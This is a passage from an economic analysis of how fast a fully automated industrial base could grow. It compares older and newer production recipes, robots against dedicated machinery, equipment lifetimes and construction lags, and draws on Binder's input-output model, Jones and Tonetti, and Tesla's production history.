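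Binder argues that the production methods of 2017 suit a robot economy poorly because manufacturers developed them for human workers at human wages. Elsewhere he compares a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers to a 2017 mill with five workers but far more machinery. Suppose both mills make the same amount of steel, and the older design costs $10 million and the newer one $14 million. If each worker earns $40,000 a year, the newer mill saves $1.8 million a year in wages, which covers the extra $4 million in a little over two years.

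Now suppose robots do the work. In the central case of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robots and computing cost about $10,800 for each worker they replace. Staffing would therefore cost about $540,000 in the older mill and about $54,000 in the newer one. The older mill then needs $10.5 million of capital in total and the newer one $14.1 million, so k is a quarter lower in the older mill.

This result depends on robots becoming cheap. The newer mill spends $4 million on machinery to do without 45 workers, or about $89,000 per worker. If robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate, replacing a worker would take $108,000 and the newer mill would need less capital. The same is true of robots like today's Digit, which would cost well over $100,000 per worker replaced.

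### Older recipes in the input-output tables

Binder looked for this effect in US input-output tables, which go back to 1947. He calculated the von Neumann growth rate for several years between then and 2017, treating labour as free so that only capital and materials counted. The rate fell by more than half over the period, and it still does if he leaves out offices and other capital that exists only to serve human workers. With round-the-clock operation, the 2017 rate is 0.85 a year, so the 1947 rate on the same basis would be above 1.7, which is a doubling time of less than five months.

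Binder's explanation is that manufacturers kept replacing workers with more and better machines. Some of the extra capital probably had other purposes. For example, a modern steel mill has pollution controls that a 1947 mill lacked.

The old tables contain no robots or computing, and many products have changed since, so a robot economy could not simply copy the recipes of 1947. Binder therefore treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each with its own recipes. The 2017 island makes all the robots and computers and ships them to the others, where they replace the workers. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each has to supply its own construction and business services. For example, a 1972 aluminium smelter uses buildings and legal services produced with 1972 recipes.

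A computer program then tries a growth rate and checks whether any combination of recipes could supply enough of every good for the whole system to grow that fast. It repeats this with other rates until it finds the highest one that works. In the fastest-growing combination, recipes from the oldest tables produce most of the heavy industrial materials, and recipes from the 1987 table produce most of the machinery.

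Binder judged that only 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables made products similar enough to compare with older ones. The most reliable comparisons use physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. A second group also uses physical units, but its products have changed somewhat. For the rest, he uses the inflation-adjusted value of shipments, mostly to compare 1987 with 2017. If the price index counts quality improvements as inflation, the old recipe will look cheaper than it was. Each group raises the growth rate substantially, but Binder is less confident in the later groups.

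The table assumes round-the-clock running, the central cost of robots and computing, and the shortest construction delays that Binder considers plausible.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 recipes without capital and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus older recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
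| The same, plus older recipes for all 97 goods, better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

The best-supported older recipes shorten the doubling time by about two months. Ignoring construction delays and assuming wear of 9% a year, a base would get the same gain by using a fifth less capital per unit of output. It would save about that much capital if all its machines for handling, forming and assembling parts were free, assuming those machines make up 20% of its capital.

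The true gain could be larger, because each industry in the model must adopt one year's entire recipe, including the parts that have since improved. Tables from other rich countries added little. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder wrote that he would expect a somewhat faster rate for China, whose economy uses more labour, but could not find reliable data.

However, older recipes can still include dedicated machines. Manufacturers in 1947 had plenty of presses, and Corning's ribbon machine was already 21 years old. The most reliable comparisons cover energy and bulk materials, whose producers mostly heat, move and process material in large quantities, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot arm should replace a bottle capper. For a metal-goods factory, an older recipe might mean keeping the press and having a robot load it instead of buying an automatic feeder.

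### Better machines and more capital

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, attribute most past US productivity growth to better machines, which seems to contradict Binder. They treat production as a set of tasks that either capital or labour can do, and find that capital's productivity at its tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. In their January draft, they put the gap at 5 points or more and warned that the numbers would change.

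The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement of what share of tasks each industry had automated by each decade. The minimum gap for US private business is 3.6 points a year, but it falls to 0.1 if automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate capital-augmenting productivity, which measures how much effective capital businesses get from each unit they own, across all tasks. This figure comes from official statistics and does not depend on ChatGPT. It fell by 1.0% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023, or by about half in total. Output per unit of capital moves in step with it as long as capital's share of income is steady. The decline is consistent with Binder's.

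Individual machines can improve while output per unit of capital falls, because businesses spread their capital over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti call this capital depletion. Suppose that in 1950 a product required ten tasks, three done by machines costing $100,000 each and seven done by people. Today, machines for the first three tasks cost half as much for the same output, but the manufacturer has also bought machines for four more tasks at $100,000 each. Equipment to produce the same output now costs $550,000 instead of $300,000.

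The next table shows what happens if robots replace the remaining people, at $30,000 of robots per task.

| Recipe | Three tasks mechanised by 1950 | Four tasks mechanised since | Three tasks never mechanised | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $300,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 | $510,000 |
| Today | $150,000 | $400,000 | $90,000 | $640,000 |
| Mixture | $150,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 | $360,000 |

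The 1950 recipe needs less capital than today's, but a mixture of the two needs much less than either. The mixture keeps the machines that improved and gives the four recently mechanised tasks to robot labour. Binder's program cannot choose it because the program cannot split up a year's recipe. Jones and Tonetti rule it out by assuming that no task returns to labour once a machine does it. That assumption is reasonable when wages are rising, but not when labour becomes more than ten times cheaper.

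Growth in capital-augmenting productivity also differs by industry. It rose by 2.6% a year in farming from 1950 to 2021. Between 1987 and 2017 it rose by 9.5% a year in computers and electronics and 0.1% in motor vehicles, and fell by 1.7% in retail and 1.2% in software publishing. Car makers automated heavily over those 30 years without losing output per unit of capital. Retail and software publishing, where it fell, would be a small part of an industrial base that mostly builds machines.

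Estimates of automation's contribution to growth vary because economists define it differently. Jones and Tonetti calculate that US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if the set of automated tasks had stayed the same. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. If only the switch from worker to machine counts as automation, its contribution is zero, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. None of these figures is evidence against using robots to staff older production methods. In the 87% calculation, people still do all the tasks that machines had not taken over by 1950, and people improve slowly, whereas factories can improve robots and make more of them.

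### How far factories would replace equipment with labour

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace capital with labour. It is the percentage by which labour used per unit of capital rises when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to capital. At an elasticity of zero, firms use labour and capital in the same proportions however cheap labour becomes. At an elasticity of one, the increase in labour used per unit of capital offsets labour's lower relative price, so labour's share of total cost stays the same.

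Most estimates lie between these values. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review by Gechert and colleagues that argues for 0.3, a study by Young that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and one by Oberfield and Raval that finds 0.5 to 0.7. If the cost of labour fell to 8% of its present level, as Binder estimates, and the cost of capital did not change, firms would use about 2.1 times as much labour per unit of capital at an elasticity of 0.3, 3.5 times at 0.5, and 5.9 times at 0.7.

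These multiples are unreliable because the estimates behind them come from small changes in wages, such as a 5% rise that might lead a factory to automate one workstation. The price of labour has never fallen by 92% at any factory. The response to such a fall could be larger than the estimates suggest, because engineers would consider designs that nobody would look at today. It could also be smaller, because once robots load every machine, adding more robots cannot replace a furnace or a large press.

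Binder applied this method to the 2017 recipes, but warns against taking the results too seriously. At his central elasticity, half of the industries cut their equipment and buildings (excluding robots and computing) per unit of output by more than half. These cuts, together with better management, shorter-lived capital and the removal of everything that serves human workers, raised the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

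### Which dedicated machines to keep

Drexler instead expects a future with far more dedicated machinery. According to *Toward deep automation*, simple specialised machines already perform most of the motions in factories, and humanoids would take over only the jobs that remain. Robots with human-like skills would be useful for unusual work, such as assembling a new production machine from unique parts. Drexler considers this work hard to automate but relatively unimportant, because it is not part of the continuous flow of production. He puts more weight on machines designed by AI and made with computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers.

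Drexler and Binder have different machines in mind. Drexler's chains of simple devices save capital, even if his thousandfold figure is far too high, whereas Binder's argument applies to machines that cost more than the robots that could do the same work. A base can follow both by keeping the machines that save capital and dropping those that save only labour. A machine saves capital if

M < (n − a) × P

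- M is the installed price of the machine.
- n is the number of robots needed to produce the same output without it.
- a is the number of robots needed to tend it.
- P is the installed cost of one robot, including its tools, computing and floor space.

The output in this comparison has to be what the base needs, not the most the machine could make.

A dedicated machine can require less capital than the robots needed to match its output. A placement machine rated at 95,000 components an hour costs about $500,000 with feeders and installation, using the higher of the two prices discussed earlier. If a humanoid could place components as fast as Figure's robots sort parcels, it would take 76 humanoids to match the machine, costing $2.9 million at $38,000 each. Even if the machine needed a robot to tend it full time, humanoids would require less capital only if they cost less than about $6,700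 each.

**A machine that saves only labour.** Suppose an automatic loader costs $200,000 and puts parts into a machine tool, replacing one person on each of two shifts and saving the factory $80,000 a year in wages. At the 38% yearly charge in Whitney's example, the loader costs $76,000 a year, so it is just worth buying. But one humanoid that worked as fast as a person could cover both shifts, and it would cost $38,000 to buy. If humanoids worked half as fast, the factory would need two, at a total price of $76,000. The loader therefore requires 2.6 to 5.3 times as much capital as the robots.

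The loader could still be worthwhile if the robots delayed the machine tool. If the tool cost $1 million and slow loading reduced its output by 20%, the factory would waste $200,000 of capital, as much as the loader costs.

For other machines, the comparison is close. If a humanoid can stack six cases a minute, matching a $1 million palletizer that handles 200 a minute would take 34 humanoids. At $38,000 each, they would cost $1.3 million, so the palletizer saves capital. At $25,000 each, they would cost $850,000, which is less than the palletizer. The humanoids would also be cheaper at $38,000 each if the factory had only 100 cases a minute to stack.

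Cheap robots therefore weaken the case for dedicated machines, especially those only a few times as fast as a robot. But today's prices exaggerate the effect, because the price of a dedicated machine includes the wages of the people who designed and built it. If AI did the design and robots did the assembly, M would fall as well as P. M could fall faster than P, because dedicated machines sell in smaller numbers, so design makes up more of their price.

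### Cheap equipment that wears out sooner

Binder concludes that fast growth also favours cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and he makes the same case in his interview with Moorhouse. At today's real interest rate of about 5%, paying extra for a durable machine makes sense. In an economy that doubles every year, that extra money could instead buy new capacity that doubles along with everything else. Such an economy would grow about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would spend most of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock.

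A rough yearly cost for a machine is

price × (return on capital + 1/life in years)

Suppose a press costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, while a lighter version with the same output costs $60,000 and lasts five.

| Return on capital | 30-year press, yearly cost | Five-year press, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8,300 | $15,000 |
| 22% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 80% | $83,000 | $60,000 |

The five-year press is the better choice once the return on capital exceeds about 22% a year. It would waste money today, but in a base growing at 0.8 a year it would save more than a quarter of the cost.

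Designing capital to last less time can reduce its cost only up to a point, because a foundation has to bear its load and a power cable has to carry its current, however soon the owner plans to replace them. Binder's model therefore limits the cost reduction for each type of capital. The limits are engineering estimates from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. Within those limits, shorter-lived capital raises the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year. About half of the increase comes from buildings and other structures, and less than a third comes from road vehicles and machinery together.

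A high return on capital also reduces one of the main risks of owning dedicated machines, that a product change will leave them idle. Suppose a press could run for ten years but has no work after the second. At a return of 5%, the first two years account for only about 24% of the present value of ten years of steady output, so the owner loses about three quarters of the press's potential value. At 80%, they account for about 80%, so the owner loses only about a fifth.

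## The time it takes to design and build dedicated machinery

High returns on capital make waiting for a machine more expensive, even though they make an idle machine less of a loss. A factory can often get a robot arm within weeks, but a bottling line takes most of a year to arrive even if its maker already has the design, and longer if it needs a new one.

### Current lead times

Robot arms are sold from catalogues. A dealer's listing, *Fanuc R-2000iA/165F w/ RJ3iB Controller Robot*, offers an older heavy-duty arm from stock in as little as two weeks. Vention's catalogue gives a lead time of four weeks for a small arm (*FANUC CRX-10iA Collaborative Robot*, 2024) and eight weeks for a larger one (*FANUC CRX-25iA Collaborative Robot*). Easy Treasure's *Yangtze River Delta robot production capacity under strain* (2026) gives the longest figure, a regional average of 16 to 18 weeks, which it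 attributes to shortages of drive chips and gearboxes. That figure is doubtful because Easy Treasure is a marketing company relaying a ministry report.

FANUC America (2026) claims that a worker can carry its new 11 kg robot arm to a job and have it ready in minutes. But an industrial cell typically takes another three to six months, because engineers have to design the gripper, fixtures and guarding and write the program.

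Some dedicated machines are catalogue products too. The dealer Alma Machinery has a new 88-ton Komatsu press in stock. MTDCNC's *Muratec Machines Ready for Quick Delivery* (2026) reports that Murata sells punch presses from stock so buyers can avoid long lead times. However, a stamping press needs a die for each part. A die typically takes two to four months to make, or about a year for a large car-body panel.

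Complete lines take longer. Krones, a German maker of bottling and packaging lines, was delivering in about 45 weeks in late 2025. A new design adds more time. Krones developed its newest line, Ingeniq, mainly from customers' feedback at a trade fair in September 2022, and the first one went into service in early 2025, almost two and a half years later. Krones calls this a milestone in the speed of its innovation. The first version fills only still water in plastic bottles, and versions for fizzy drinks, cans and glass are to follow.

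| Equipment | Lead time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Older Fanuc arm | 2 weeks | dealer's stock |
| Small and medium collaborative arms | 4 to 8 weeks | catalogue, 2024 |
| Small standard press | in stock | dealer's listing |
| Component placement machine | 1 to 4 months | typical |
| Complete robot cell | 3 to 6 months after the arm arrives | typical |
| Bottling line, existing design | about 45 weeks | Krones, late 2025 |
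| Press line for car bodies | 1 to 2 years | typical |
| Bottling line, new design | almost 2.5 years | Krones, first line |

"Typical" again means a round figure from general engineering knowledge.

Customers can spend much of a long lead time waiting for earlier orders to be filled. Krones' *Letter from the Executive Board* reports €4.19 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025 and revenue of €5.66 billion that year. At that rate, the company would need about 38 weeks to fill those orders, so a new customer spends much of the 45 weeks waiting.

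Queues have probably grown since then. *Machinery Orders Run 32% Ahead of 2025, but Shipments Cannot Keep Up*, a digest of industry news on TWBS's company blog, reports that Japanese machine-tool orders in June were 52.8% higher than a year earlier.

Time in a queue delays the buyer but ties up little capital, because work on the machine has not started. The build lag starts when the manufacturer begins to commit materials and labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the effective lag is about half the construction time, because materials are added throughout the build rather than all at the start. If half of Krones' 45 weeks were spent in the queue, the build would take about 22 weeks and the effective lag would be 11 weeks, or 0.2 years.

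### Growth with a lag

Suppose each dollar of working capital makes a dollars of new capital a year, and the new capital starts work L years later. Ignoring wear, the capital starting work today comes from output L years ago, when the base was smaller:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the base grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) at that time. Substituting this into the equation gives

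g = a × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because each year of waiting loses more when growth is faster. The equation can be solved quickly by trial and error. For a = 1.6 and L = 1, a guess of 1 gives 0.59 on the right-hand side, which is below the guess, and a guess of 0.5 gives 0.97, which is above it. A guess of 0.75 gives 0.756, which is close enough.

Now compare two bases:

- **Quick machines.** Capital makes 0.8 of its own value a year and starts work after 0.1 years. The base grows at about 0.74 a year.
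- **Slow-to-build machines.** Capital makes 1.6 times its own value a year but starts work after a full year. The base grows at about 0.75 a year.

Both bases double in about 11 months. The second produces twice as much per unit of capital, but the extra wait of 0.9 years cancels almost all of the benefit.

A long lag also reduces the effect of further improvements in the machines. If the second base's capital became ten times as productive (a = 16), its growth rate would be only 2.7 times as high, at about 2.05 a year. Without a lag, it would be ten times as high.

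The formula also gives a break-even for choosing between two machines. If one takes ΔL years longer to start work and the base doubles every T years, the slower one has to produce more per unit of capital by a factor of

2^(ΔL / T)

| Doubling time of the base | 3 months' extra lag | 1 year's extra lag | 2 years' extra lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 2 years | 1.09 | 1.4 | 2 |
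| 1 year | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |

At today's growth rates, a manufacturer can almost ignore this delay. In a base that doubles every year, an extra year of delay would cancel out most of the palletizer's 2.6-fold advantage over cobots, but much less of the placement machine's ninefold advantage over a small arm. If the effective lag on a repeat order is about 0.2 years, against perhaps 0.1 for a robot, the dedicated machine needs an advantage of only 7% to make up for the longer lag at that growth rate.

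### Binder's results for equipment

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds lags to the full input-output model, with one lag for structures and another for everything else. The table gives annual growth rates, assuming round-the-clock operation and the central cost of robots and computing.

| Average equipment lag | No lag for structures | Half a year for structures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 |
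| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.58 |

An average lag of half a year corresponds to about a year of building. If the lag for structures stays at half a year, raising the equipment lag from 0.1 to 0.5 years lengthens the doubling time from about 12.6 to 14.3 months.

This effect is smaller than the formula for a single kind of capital would give, because structures make up about half of the capital in the fastest-growing mix. The model also counts only part of the cost of waiting, because today's equipment prices already include some of it. Tying up money for two years at 5% interest adds about 10% to the cost.

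The longer lag in the table applies to all equipment, including trucks and robots. Suppose only the machines that handle, form and assemble parts took longer to build, and that they made up 20% of the base's capital, or about 40% of its equipment. Growth would then fall from 0.66 to about 0.63. If these machines also needed half as much capital, the share formula implies that growth would rise to roughly 0.7, more than offsetting the delay.

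Binder's lags leave out time spent waiting in queues. For example, a power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one. Leaving out this wait is reasonable for an industrial base with balanced industries, but queues could be long at the start. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers in the first years after full automation, partly because the machine tools needed to make more machinery are in short supply.

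### Designing a machine once and copying it

Engineers design a machine only once, but the lag L applies to every copy. While they work on the design, the base can keep growing with the machines it already has. Slow design work therefore delays the faster growth but does not lower the growth rate the base eventually reaches.

The delay can still leave the base much smaller. Suppose a base grows at 0.74 a year with quick machines, and a new generation with a = 1.6 and L = 0.3 would let it grow at 1.14. If the design takes two and a half years instead of six months, the base spends two more years at the lower rate and ends up less than half as large as it would have been. This exaggerates the effect for a real base, because better machinery for making parts would not double the productivity of power stations and buildings.

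Dedicated machinery must be redesigned each time the product changes, so robots are more useful while a product is changing often, even if a faster machine would suit the final version.

### Drexler's reply and the evidence for it

To address the design bottleneck, Drexler proposes in *Toward deep automation* that AI design each machine to suit the tools that will make its parts. Those tools need detailed programs, but Drexler thinks this programming is usually straightforward to automate if the design fits what the tools can make. General-purpose robots or people would assemble the parts, and the robots could also do repairs.

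The time this would save depends on the steps that remain. Suppose a special assembly machine takes 12 months: three to design, four to make and buy the parts, two to assemble, two to debug and one to ship and install. Instant design would cut the total to nine months. If round-the-clock machining and robot assembly also cut the six months for parts and assembly to two, the total would fall to five months, including two for debugging.

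Debugging is hard to skip because some faults appear only when real parts run through the machine. To show with 95% confidence that a station jams less than once in 100,000 cycles, engineers need about 300,000 cycles without a jam. That takes 42 hours at half a second per cycle and more than 17 days at five seconds. Each jam may require a new part, and the count then has to start again.

Drexler expects factories to mass-produce single-motion devices. If they did, engineers could order standard ones from stock, as they now order small presses. Engineers would still have to arrange and test the devices, but would no longer wait months for special parts.

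There is evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI helps with parts of this work:

- Krones' annual report for 2025 says that digital tools such as AI speed up many of its processes and shorten turnaround times. It does not give the saving or say how much of it concerns machine design.
- Thyssenkrupp's automation business, which builds production lines, planned to introduce a Siemens AI assistant worldwide from 2025. The assistant helps engineers write control code and configure sensors.
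- CloudNC, a British software company, claims that its software can automate up to 80% of the programming needed to machine some kinds of part.
- The Chinese chess-robot company that Drexler quotes credits AI with cutting the cost of its robot arm.

These are all companies' claims about their own work or products, and none compares design times for a complete production machine before and after the use of AI. They make Drexler's expectation plausible for control code and machining programs, but give much less support to the idea that AI can already design a reliable production line from scratch. AI is improving quickly at programming and engineering calculations, so the design stage could become shorter well before the other stages do.

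### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla's attempt to automate production of the Model 3, its first mass-market car, shows how much debugging can delay production. In mid-2017 the company planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of the year, but it made only 2,425 in the whole fourth quarter.

Part of the problem was the line that assembled battery modules in Nevada. Tesla's automation subsidiary in Germany built and tested a replacement, then took it apart to ship it across the Atlantic. Meanwhile, Tesla relied partly on semi-automated lines. At its car plant in Fremont, California, it removed a complex network of conveyors that did not work well enough. In April 2018 Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and said that humans were underrated.

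Tesla then set up another assembly line, with much less automation, in a large tent at Fremont. Musk said this took three weeks. The company reached its target six months late, in the last week of June 2018, when it made 5,031 Model 3s, about 20% of them on the tent line.

This is weak evidence for robots over dedicated machines, because the automation that failed included robot arms as well as conveyors. Workers succeeded because they could start quickly and cope with parts and processes that still had problems. A humanoid would offer the same advantage only if it matched their dexterity and judgement. In a base that doubled every year, a six-month delay would be as harmful as a 41% increase in capital per unit of output, so a labour-intensive line that could be set up quickly could be the right first step even if it were less efficient.

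### Tesla's battery lines

In September 2020 Tesla announced a larger battery cell, the 4680, and a new assembly process in which cells would move through the line continuously, as bottles do in a bottling plant, instead of stopping at each station. Tesla claimed that one line would have seven times the output of a conventional line.

It also projected a 69% cut in investment per gigawatt-hour of yearly capacity, which would mean 3.2 times as much output from the same capital. About half of the cut, 34 percentage points, was to come from changes in the cell factory, including a dry process for coating the electrodes that would eliminate large drying ovens. The rest depended on changes to the cell, its materials and the car, so the projection did not attribute the whole 69% to continuous motion.

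Tesla aimed to have 100 gigawatt-hours of annual cell production capacity in 2022 but did not announce its 100-millionth cell until September 2024. At roughly 90 watt-hours per cell, those cells could together store about 9 gigawatt-hours, less than a tenth of the planned output for one year.

The main difficulty was the chemistry and handling of the dry electrodes. Tesla first reported making both electrodes by the dry process at its Texas plant in early 2026, more than five years after the announcement. Its production milestones are cell counts and do not show investment per gigawatt-hour, so they cannot confirm the projected saving.

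An industrial base that doubled every year with ordinary battery lines would be 32 times as large after the five years needed to develop a new process. AI and round-the-clock experiments might shorten that time, but it would still make sense to build the ordinary lines first and switch when the new process worked.

### How manufacturers make humanoids

Humanoid makers are already moving from general-purpose to dedicated equipment for some parts. When Figure presented its BotQ factory in March 2025, it said many parts of its earlier robots were made on computer-controlled machine tools. These tools can make almost any shape without a special mould, which suits a design that changes often, but they are slow. For the next model, Figure chose injection moulding, die casting and stamping. It said some parts that had taken more than a week to machine would take less than 20 seconds in a steel mould.

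The first BotQ line was designed for up to 12,000 robots a year, far below the millions of units that make a typical dedicated assembly machine worthwhile. A mould can pay for itself sooner because it fits a standard moulding machine, which can make other parts the rest of the time. A humanoid also contains dozens of motors and gears, many of them alike. With 30 similar actuators per robot, 12,000 robots a year would need 360,000 actuators.

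Assembly is harder to automate. Manufacturers mostly describe factories where people assemble the robots at workstations and use machines and software to test them. Figure planned to have its humanoids help on its own production line. Apptronik, a humanoid maker in Texas, announced in 2025 that the contract manufacturer Jabil would build its Apollo robot and test it on simple factory jobs such as sorting and moving parts. The companies hoped the robots would eventually help build more Apollos.

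Under these plans, robots would not be reproducing themselves. A humanoid that carries trays of motors saves some human labour, but winding machines still make the motors, dies shape the castings and placement machines assemble the circuit boards. In early 2026 Tesla said it would replace its Model S and Model X production in Fremont with a line for Optimus, and that its long-term goal was a million robots a year. At that volume, it would make sense to use dedicated machines for many of the parts.

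### Which machines would come first

Forethought expects humanoids to be prominent early on because they can work with existing equipment and so can be used before new factories are built. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and building it faster costs more. It expects large efficiency gains later, when engineers no longer have to make machines compatible with people.

However, humanoids may not have to come first. Forethought also describes an earlier stage in which AI advises human workers using cameras and microphones. If AI could design good production machinery at that stage, people could build and maintain it before any humanoid was skilled enough to do so. This would fit Drexler's view that machine design matters more than humanlike robots.

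Binder expects general-purpose machines to change shape as well. Most of the robots in the growing economy he describes are arms on factory floors, self-driving construction vehicles and manipulators on mobile bases. Engineers could mount a drill directly on a robot's arm instead of having the robot grip one made for a human hand. Such changes take much less time than designing a new production line, and would let a factory improve its robots while it waited for faster machines.

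A growing base can also order dedicated machines before it has enough work for them. For example, the screw header became cheaper than lathe cells above about 2.1 million screws a year. If the base needs 1.1 million screws a year now and its demand doubles annually, it will need 2.2 million by the time a header with a one-year delivery time arrives, so the header will be worth having immediately. Fast growth makes delays more harmful, but it also shortens the time that a new machine is underused.

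At full load, the palletizer's 2.6-fold advantage in capital over cobots would outweigh an extra year's lag if the base took more than about nine months to double. The placement machine's ninefold advantage would outweigh the same lag if doubling took more than about four months. Manufacturers already sell both kinds of machine as standard products, so the extra lag should usually be well under a year, and the machines could remain worthwhile at even faster growth.
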